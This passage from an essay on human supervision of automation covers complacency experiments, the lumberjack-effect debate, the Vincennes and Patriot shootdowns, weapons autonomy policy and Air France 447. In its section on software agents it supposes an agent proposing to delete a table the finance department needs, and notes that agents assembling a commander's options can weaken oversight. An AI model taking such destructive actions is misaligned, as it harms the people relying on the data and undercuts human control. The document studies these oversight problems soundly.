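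People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. The detection rate of people whose computer had constant reliability stayed low throughout the ten periods. Their rate improved after the computer stopped working altogether, but it still didn't reach the other group's.

The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so some neglect of the gauges was reasonable. But the people who caught more faults did no worse on the other two tasks. The rest could apparently have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse on those tasks, which supports calling their behaviour complacency.

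People whose computer consistently missed seven of every 16 faults monitored it about as poorly as people whose computer consistently missed two. The experiment had so few participants that it could have failed to detect a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that people can become complacent about even a mediocre machine if its performance is consistent.

The researchers drew their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who thought that people often form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and confirm that view each time the device behaves the same way. It would be harder to form such a view of a machine whose reliability keeps changing. The results fit this account, but the researchers didn't measure what the participants believed about the computer.

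Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total. The difference between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So people missed the faults because they had other things to do, not because the faults were hard to see. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so this result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's claim about longer watches.

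Handing the task back from time to time is a more practical way to keep a supervisor alert than making a useful machine less consistent. Bainbridge had already rejected the related idea of making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and letting the computer do it. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back.

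Ten minutes of automation was apparently too short to damage performance, but people reported only some of the oddities that the experimenters had planted in the computer's behaviour. They reported 50% in the joystick task, 40% on the gauges and 25% in fuel management. They had to report them from memory afterwards, so they may have noticed some and forgotten them.

### Sharing the task

Sharing a task between a person and a machine seems sensible if full automation weakens understanding and manual work is slow. Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels of automation on Endsley's scale with 30 university students. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many to eliminate, so the students had to decide which mattered most. Over four ten-minute trials, the experimenters either returned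 control to the student for a minute at random moments or froze the task to ask about situational awareness.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. Performance fell when the student and the computer both suggested strategies. The students had to read and compare the suggestions while the boxes kept moving.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that automating the execution of a task helped most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse when the automation failed.

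Letting the computer choose among the options reduced workload and improved awareness, though performance rose only slightly. This seems to conflict with the 1995 experiment, where awareness fell as the expert system took over. A likely reason is that the students had so many boxes to deal with that handing over the choice left them more attention for the screen as a whole. Bainbridge describes a similar split among pilots, who reported planning less deeply when the autopilot was handling unusual flying conditions, but more deeply in an aircraft emergency, when it freed them to think about the emergency. Automation may therefore improve people's awareness of the tasks it leaves to them while reducing their awareness of what it does itself.

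### Taller trees and harder falls

Individual experiments of this kind are small, and their results often disagree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general pattern behind these results, in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The pattern is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Three of these researchers had helped write the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that is the main evidence for the effect.

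Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated Kendall's τ. With no ties, τ is (C − D)/N, where C is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the total number of pairs. For example, in an experiment with three degrees of automation, if performance improves with more automation in two of the three pairs and worsens in the third, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The meta-analysis then averaged τ across experiments.

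| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation stops | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The evidence for better routine performance is solid, but the evidence for the other three results is weaker than the slogan about trees suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the result for routine performance would remain below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five experiments showed a loss of situational awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. τ records only the order of the results, so it can't show whether recovery took two seconds longer or two minutes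 longer.

Automation that only gathers or analyses information leaves the person to choose an action. The best-known conclusion of the meta-analysis is that people seem to become much more vulnerable to automation's failures once it also selects the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

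The second figure is less conclusive than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the automation stopped. Two researchers worked on both of those experiments and on the meta-analysis. One of the two experiments also found no loss of situational awareness, so lost awareness can't fully explain the poor recovery. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis, because choosing an action forces a person to work out what the information means, but it is not yet an established threshold.

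In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation, even at intermediate levels, seemed to add some risk after a failure. The researchers advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when recovery from a failure is a serious concern, although this gives up some of automation's benefit in routine operation.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. With support from a computerised system, the crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system by hand and at three higher degrees of automation.

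Situational awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it was predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not find the expected drop in workload, or the expected decline in performance when something failed. They advised designers to be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a presentation subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", they had already traced their doubts to earlier experiments.

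Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation itself, such as the procedure system suggesting a wrong step. In the simulator, a valve failed to close while the computerised procedures continued to work correctly. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid might help them more.

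They also questioned the measure of awareness, which was based on operators' answers about how important various plant parameters were in the current situation. An operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, so a crew could score well from general knowledge of the plant while losing track of its actual state.

Their remaining criticisms concern the strength of the evidence. The experiment had eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference in performance, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. The operators' ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

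In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. In a separate exchange with Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers can't predict the behaviour of complex systems by extending results from simple ones. The dispute resumed in 2024 over what should count as an automation failure.

Wickens and colleagues are right about the valve, because an experiment in which the aid never fails can't show how people cope when it does. The small number of crews is a weaker defence, since it might explain why an effect didn't appear but not why awareness increased. Dismissing that increase requires rejecting the measure of awareness, and the case for that is reasonable but not conclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that we can infer little about experienced teams from the evidence for the lumberjack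 effect. Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the effect applies to complex real-world work is still an open question.

### From control rooms to software agents

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on human factors to see what they imply for automated office work. They warn that most of this research concerns people controlling technical systems, often in emergencies, so its findings don't transfer directly to office work. For example, the developer is under less time pressure than the students with the moving boxes.

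The developer is an expert, as the nuclear operators were, but their expertise included the procedures. A plant's test procedures are written before the shift begins, and trained crews know roughly what should come next. An agent generates its steps as it goes, so the developer has no familiar procedure to compare them with and may not know why the agent chose a particular table, even if she knows databases well.

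What has gone wrong also matters. Suppose the shop's website stops working and a reliable agent guides her through the diagnosis. Her situation then resembles that of the crews with the broken valve, and a more capable agent may well improve her awareness. But if the agent proposes to delete a table that the finance department needs, the automation itself is wrong, and the laboratory findings are the better guide, even though the participants were mostly students.

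Much of the laboratory evidence on recovery comes from automation that stopped working and visibly returned control to the person, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a table usually carries on as normal. The complacency experiments are closer to this case, because the green light stayed on when the computer missed a fault. Their participants were also busy with other work, as developers often are while they wait for an agent. A developer who only watched the agent would probably catch more of its mistakes, at least for the first half hour, but she would save little time by using it.

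The experiments give her a reason to choose the tables herself. The agent could list the old tables with their sizes, their owners and the programs that read them, and she could decide which ones to delete. This would take longer than approving the agent's proposals one by one. But to choose, she would have to find out what the tables were for, and she might then come across the tax export before anything was deleted.

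## Air defence crews: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence crews also supervise automated systems, using live missiles, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes in detail. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting incorrect computer classifications.

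### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that can track many aircraft and ships at once. On the morning of 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American commanders had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

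The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded data on the aircraft | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49–06:50 | About 40 miles away | The crew starts radio warnings, and a report of an F-14 spreads |
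| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, but the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | An operator starts to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

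All 290 people on the airliner died. It had stayed inside its air corridor and climbed steadily from take-off.

The crew's first mistake was identifying the airliner as an Iranian F-14. Ships and aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which send a radio query that another craft's transponder answers with a code. An operator on Vincennes picked up a single answer in a military code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was sending only a civilian code. The operator had pointed the query at the Bandar Abbas area, and the setting that selects answers by distance did not follow the aircraft automatically. The inquiry thought the answer might have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

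The second mistake was about altitude. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending about 1,000 feet per mile. At five or six miles a minute, that would have been a dive of at least 5,000 feet a minute, but the tapes show an average climb of roughly 1,600 feet a minute. An error in one digit can't explain a gap that large, and the petty officer's own console would have displayed the climb.

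The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed position, course and speed, but they could not show altitude in real time. It appeared only on small read-outs at individual consoles. Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat, and relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. This officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking the read-out directly in front of him.

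### The descent that never happened

The inquiry called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how the petty officer could report the opposite of what his console displayed. They attributed the error to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects or misperceives information that doesn't fit. The petty officer had no doubt that an F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings, and an attacking fighter might well dive. Gunfire and a violent turn at 30 knots added to the strain. Three other members of the crew supported his report, but it isn't clear that any of them reached it independently.

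The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a rival explanation. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had by then switched the airliner to 4131, the number used by a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. On this account, every altitude in the system was right, but Rogers was given accurate information about the wrong aircraft because the airliner's track number had changed.

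The mix-up doesn't explain everything. The petty officer testified that he reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and at nine. Those distances fit the airliner, and the jet's read-out would presumably have shown a different range. According to the inquiry's summary, the airliner also received track number 4131 within seconds of detection, so it is puzzling that Rogers was still using 4474 minutes later. Both explanations could be partly true if the answer about the wrong aircraft gave the crew the idea of a descent and the petty officer then kept repeating it.

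Scenario fulfilment is also hard to test, because it could explain almost any false report that matched a crew's fears. The medical team reached Bahrain only after the formal hearing had closed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded in his endorsement of the report that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reported descent with the data.

Another objection to blaming one man's stress is that it leaves out what his superiors had told the crew to expect. Local directives required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have counted as a possible attacker and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He also thought the altitude error was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. But General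 George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

The sequence of events slightly favours Crist. At 20 miles, Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14, but he held his fire because it was emitting no electronic signals of an attack. He fired after hearing that it was descending. By then it was also much closer and he thought he couldn't wait any longer, so nobody can tell how much each factor influenced him. Crowe had some reason to play down the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first told the public that the airliner was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying faster than it really was.

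The captain of USS Sides correctly judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner, because his radar showed a gradual climb and he detected none of a fighter's emissions. He assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he didn't pass this on, and Rogers never got a second opinion from outside the ship. Vincennes did have better equipment and data, but its crew didn't understand the situation any better.

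Crowe recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and separating vital information from the rest, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the situation just before firing. Crist ordered a correction to the directive on tracks from Iran and suggested testing crews under realistic stress. Displaying "ascending" might well have saved the airliner if the altitude report was decisive, but if the track numbers were to blame, it would have helped only if Rogers had selected the right aircraft.

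### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and shorter-range missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", and the system fires unless the operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks automatic fire made sense for Safeguard, because the risk of hitting the wrong object mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Its automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the computer's decisions.

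When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use its automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War changed this, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to carry out each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army came home confident in the automatic mode and then cut its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning about this approach. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

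### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight UTC on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. On their display, the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile flying straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

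The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, although the crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might have. The Tornado matched these criteria as it came in to land.

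The battery queried the aircraft by IFF and got no answer. The lack of an answer was already one of the computer's criteria, so it gave the crew no new reason to believe the classification, though they may have taken it as confirmation. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which triggered no warning in the cockpit.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both types. The lack of a direct link to headquarters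 seems more important, because people there may have known where friendly aircraft were even if the Tornado's transponder had failed.

The inquiry thought waiting would also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training covered generic threats and included little on false alarms.

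The American investigation was less critical of Patriot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed those rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the Army operated it. The British account is more convincing, because a transponder can always fail, and a safe system would need another way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

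### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before batteries fired on anything else. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but not fire. This put a person back in control, but only as long as everyone remembered how the two settings worked together.

On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the Army later attributed the track to interference between radars. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

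Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been, and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles hit the aircraft while its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The Tornado was a real aircraft that had been mislabelled, but in this case the ballistic missile did not exist. The Patriot crew did not know an F/A-18 was involved, so examining it more carefully would not have helped them. They needed evidence that the missile track was false, or a clear warning that "ready" meant "fire".

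An Army board found that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer's order was still a mistake, but a reprimand doesn't change a control that fires when someone means only to prepare to fire, and other people will make the same mistake.

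The Register also describes a near miss in which a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" The other two crews received no such warning from a person outside their system.

### Training a crew to doubt

The general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Similar conditions had produced complacency in the laboratory, and the crews were also under an official policy of trusting the machine. Hawley thinks crews had learned to carry out drills by rote, and that the Army had come to judge their readiness by their success in those drills. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

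Hawley's account is partly about his own warnings coming true, and he had no group of better-trained crews for comparison. However, the British inquiry reached a similar conclusion about training from the evidence of one shootdown. Hawley doubts that training is enough, and has come to think it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But he does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because people approving one shot at a time could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

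It is difficult to say from these two cases how much crews should trust their equipment, because more trust in the displayed data would have helped on Vincennes, while the Patriot crews needed to trust the computer less. Crews do better to check an important report against a second source. Rogers's adviser could have done this by glancing at a read-out, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed a working link to headquarters.

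The Army changed its training so that crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classifications. It also added oversight to the steps that lead to a launch. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they were proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

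The strictest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but a ballistic missile often left too little time to get approval. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came.

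The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. With these measures, the Tornado's crew would have known that friendly batteries could not identify their aircraft by IFF. A procedure for returning without IFF already existed, but the crew had no reason to use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

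### American policy on human judgment

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and sets conditions for developing and using such weapons.

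Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides, and noted that the new text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". Hawley's experience supports the complaint about vagueness. He writes that air defence systems had to be under "positive human control" for roughly twenty years, but that nobody clearly defined the term and developers considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console. Under that interpretation, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have met the requirement.

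It makes sense for the level of human judgment to vary by weapon. A system that intercepts missiles needs more freedom than one that attacks buildings, and a rule requiring approval for each shot might leave troops undefended. But this doesn't explain why the directive should leave the level for a particular weapon unstated.

The policy has been under revision in 2026. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the existing definitions needed updating but not replacing. That month a Senate panel also approved its own rules (Arms Control Association,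 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its vote did not make them law.

One dispute is whether the directive should cover software that chooses targets for other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though the decision increasingly happens in the software that commands it. CSIS wants more autonomy soon, so it is not making this argument to slow adoption. The 2003 shootdowns support its point about definitions, since in both cases the missile worked as designed and the error was in the classification. The target lists discussed earlier raise the same problem, with a longer gap between the software's choice and the strike.

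The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department set deadlines in December for establishing a new command devoted to them.

### What a veto is worth

The value of an operator's power to veto a launch depends on whether the operator can tell a wrong launch from a right one. Suppose a computer classifies 100 tracks as hostile missiles, but ten are friendly aircraft, and it never applies this label to a track that answers an IFF query. An operator who checks for an IFF answer will find none for any of the 100 tracks. The check can't separate the aircraft from the missiles, so the operator can only approve every launch, refuse every launch or guess.

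If the operator also has a separate air picture from headquarters, it might correctly identify eight of the ten aircraft but mistake two of the 90 missiles for aircraft. An operator who follows it prevents eight wrong launches and lets two missiles through. This does more good than harm unless a missile getting through is more than four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That might be true for a battery under attack, so even a veto based on independent evidence isn't always worth using.

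Even without a second source, an operator can use a veto to delay action until more evidence arrives. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's own movements would probably have corrected the computer's classification. Waiting alone would help the developer with the "orders_archive" table less, because the table would not provide new evidence on its own.

Commanders may soon face a harder version of the problem these air defence crews faced. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose software agents will search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such agents choose which sources to consult. A commander could then judge an option against a picture of the situation that the same agents had assembled. The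 paper warns that an operator's presence does not establish human oversight, because delegating to agents can weaken the operator's mental model and leave less time to intervene.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not assess whether people can supervise these systems, because that requires experiments on the operators as well as the software. One such experiment could plant false options among real ones and count how many commanders reject them, first with only the agents' material and then with a separate source of information.

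## Air France Flight 447 and the sudden return of control to the pilots

Unlike the computers on Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries, which kept running while their crews made mistakes, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 switched itself off. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of 1 June 2009, and the disconnection left two copilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The engines and flight controls had responded normally to the pilots throughout.

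*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from recorders that lay on the seabed for 23 months.

### From cruise to impact

The captain had left the cockpit for a routine rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot flying from the right seat was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The copilot monitoring from the left seat had more than twice as many.

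An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Time since disconnection | Instruments and warnings | Crew | Missing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:10 | An alarm signals the disconnection. The left speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice | The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up | Perception: the speed readings have failed |
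| 0:11 | A screen lists systems that have switched off | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and reads out messages | Comprehension: why the autopilot disconnected and which procedure applies |
| About 0:25 | The altimeters show a rapid climb | The monitoring pilot tells his colleague to descend. He lowers the nose, but not enough | Projection: the climb will use up their speed |
| 0:46 | The stall warning sounds continuously, and the aircraft soon starts to shake | The pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose. Neither pilot mentions the warning | Comprehension: they are about to stall |
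| 1:37 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops | The captain returns, and the copilots say they have lost control | Comprehension: the aircraft has stalled |
| From about 2:12 | The stall warning restarts when the nose comes down | The pilot flying pulls back at least twice as it sounds | Comprehension: lowering the nose is correct |
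| 3:27 | The aircraft approaches 10,000 feet | The pilot flying calls out the altitude. Both pilots then move their controls at once | Comprehension: they can see the descent but not its cause |

The last column is an inference from what the pilots said and did, since nobody could question them.

The climb caused most of the aircraft's loss of speed. An aircraft that trades speed for height follows ½v₁² − ½v₂² = gh, where v₁ and v₂ are its speeds before and after, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height gained. An aircraft with a true airspeed of about 460 knots would slow to roughly 380 knots in a climb of 3,000 feet, even if thrust exactly balanced drag. Drag also rose, and near the top of the climb the displayed speed was down to 185 knots, although displayed speed is lower than true speed in thin air. BEA's simulation suggests that if the pilot flying had left the controls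 alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but stayed near its altitude.

### How three speed readings failed together

An airliner calculates its speed from the difference between two pressures. Tubes called pitot probes face the oncoming air and measure its total pressure, while other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three pitot probes, each used for a separate speed calculation. Its flight-control computers normally use the middle value and reject any that differs too much from the other two.

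Having three airspeed probes protects against one bad probe, but ice crystals probably blocked all three within seconds of each other. The computers could no longer determine which speed was right, so they rejected all three readings.

The blockage affected other readings too. In BEA's worked example, when a blocked probe makes the displayed speed fall from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3, the displayed altitude also falls by about 300 feet. The pilot flying may have pulled the nose up partly to regain altitude the aircraft had not lost.

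The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right display for at most 61. The monitoring pilot accidentally prolonged the error on the right display by switching his colleague's display to another source just as the original one was recovering. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displays agreed again, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

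Airbus and Air France already knew that ice could block the probes. Air France had begun replacing them with a different model and fitted the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

### Messages without a cause

The flight-control computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the pilots' screen showed no message about the conflict. It showed messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust. BEA lists the lack of a clear display of the speed conflict as a contributing factor in the accident.

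One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have encouraged the pilot flying to think the aircraft was going too fast. Airline training also linked shaking with excessive speed, although on the A330 such shaking occurs only near a stall. The pilot said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Less than a minute earlier he had applied full thrust, which suggests he had also taken some notice of the stall warning.

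Airbus had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, in which pilots switch off the remaining automation, then set a pitch and thrust known to keep the aircraft safe. Both copilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the stream of messages they faced that night. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why neither pilot recalled the procedure even after both had noticed the bad speed readings.

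### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when people act as though an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. In the A330's normal mode, called normal law, computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. On Flight 447, the computers rejected the speed readings and switched to alternate law, which lacks this protection, so the same pull on the stick could now stall the aircraft.

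The monitoring pilot read out the change to alternate law, so at least one pilot had perceived it. BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant, and may have dismissed the stall warning because he believed the aircraft could not stall. The stick gave little indication of an approaching stall. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot usually has to pull back more and more as it nears a stall, but the A330 in alternate law can slow into one without any pull.

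The flight director, which displays crossbars showing the pilot where to point the nose, also changed mode. Before the failure it was set to maintain cruising altitude. The crossbars then disappeared and returned several times as the speed readings changed. At one point they returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the aircraft's rate at the time. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they returned with a target of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot called out the new mode.

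If the pilot flying was following the bars to stay level, doing so was taking the aircraft further into the stall. The aircraft's nose stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. This is consistent with him following the bars but doesn't prove it, since he may have been looking elsewhere.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. These sensors are unreliable in weak airflow, so the computers ignore their readings when all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots. This rule prevents false alarms, but it assumes that an aircraft in flight will not measure such low speeds.

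During Flight 447's stall, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the measured speeds fell below the limit, and the stall warning stopped even though the stall had worsened. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the sensor readings became valid again and the warning restarted. It stopped again when he pulled back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would therefore have learned to pull back when he needed to lower the nose.

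This reversal helps explain why the captain did not recognise the stall when he returned. He had missed the climb, and he found the aircraft falling fast with its nose up, its engines near full power, and a stall warning that came and went. The reversal can't explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded correctly for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by the time the warning became misleading.

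### Did the crew lose situational awareness?

People often explain accidents like this by saying that the crew lost situational awareness. According to the BEA, an internal Air France safety review placed "situational awareness" among the leading causes of many of the airline's incidents.

The psychologist John Flach warned in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995) that such explanations can be circular. An investigator infers from a pilot's wrong actions that he had lost awareness, then uses the loss of awareness to explain those actions. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that terms of this kind replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong. Dekker also thinks they invite blame, because an investigator who knows the outcome can always find something the operator should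 have noticed.

Flight 447 gives these critics some support. "Lost" suggests that the pilots once had the knowledge they needed, but they never knew why the autopilot had disconnected. Poor understanding was also common among crews who survived the same kind of failure. BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable speed readings on A330s and similar A340s. Four crews did not identify the problem, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 applied the procedure for it. All 13 crews kept control, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

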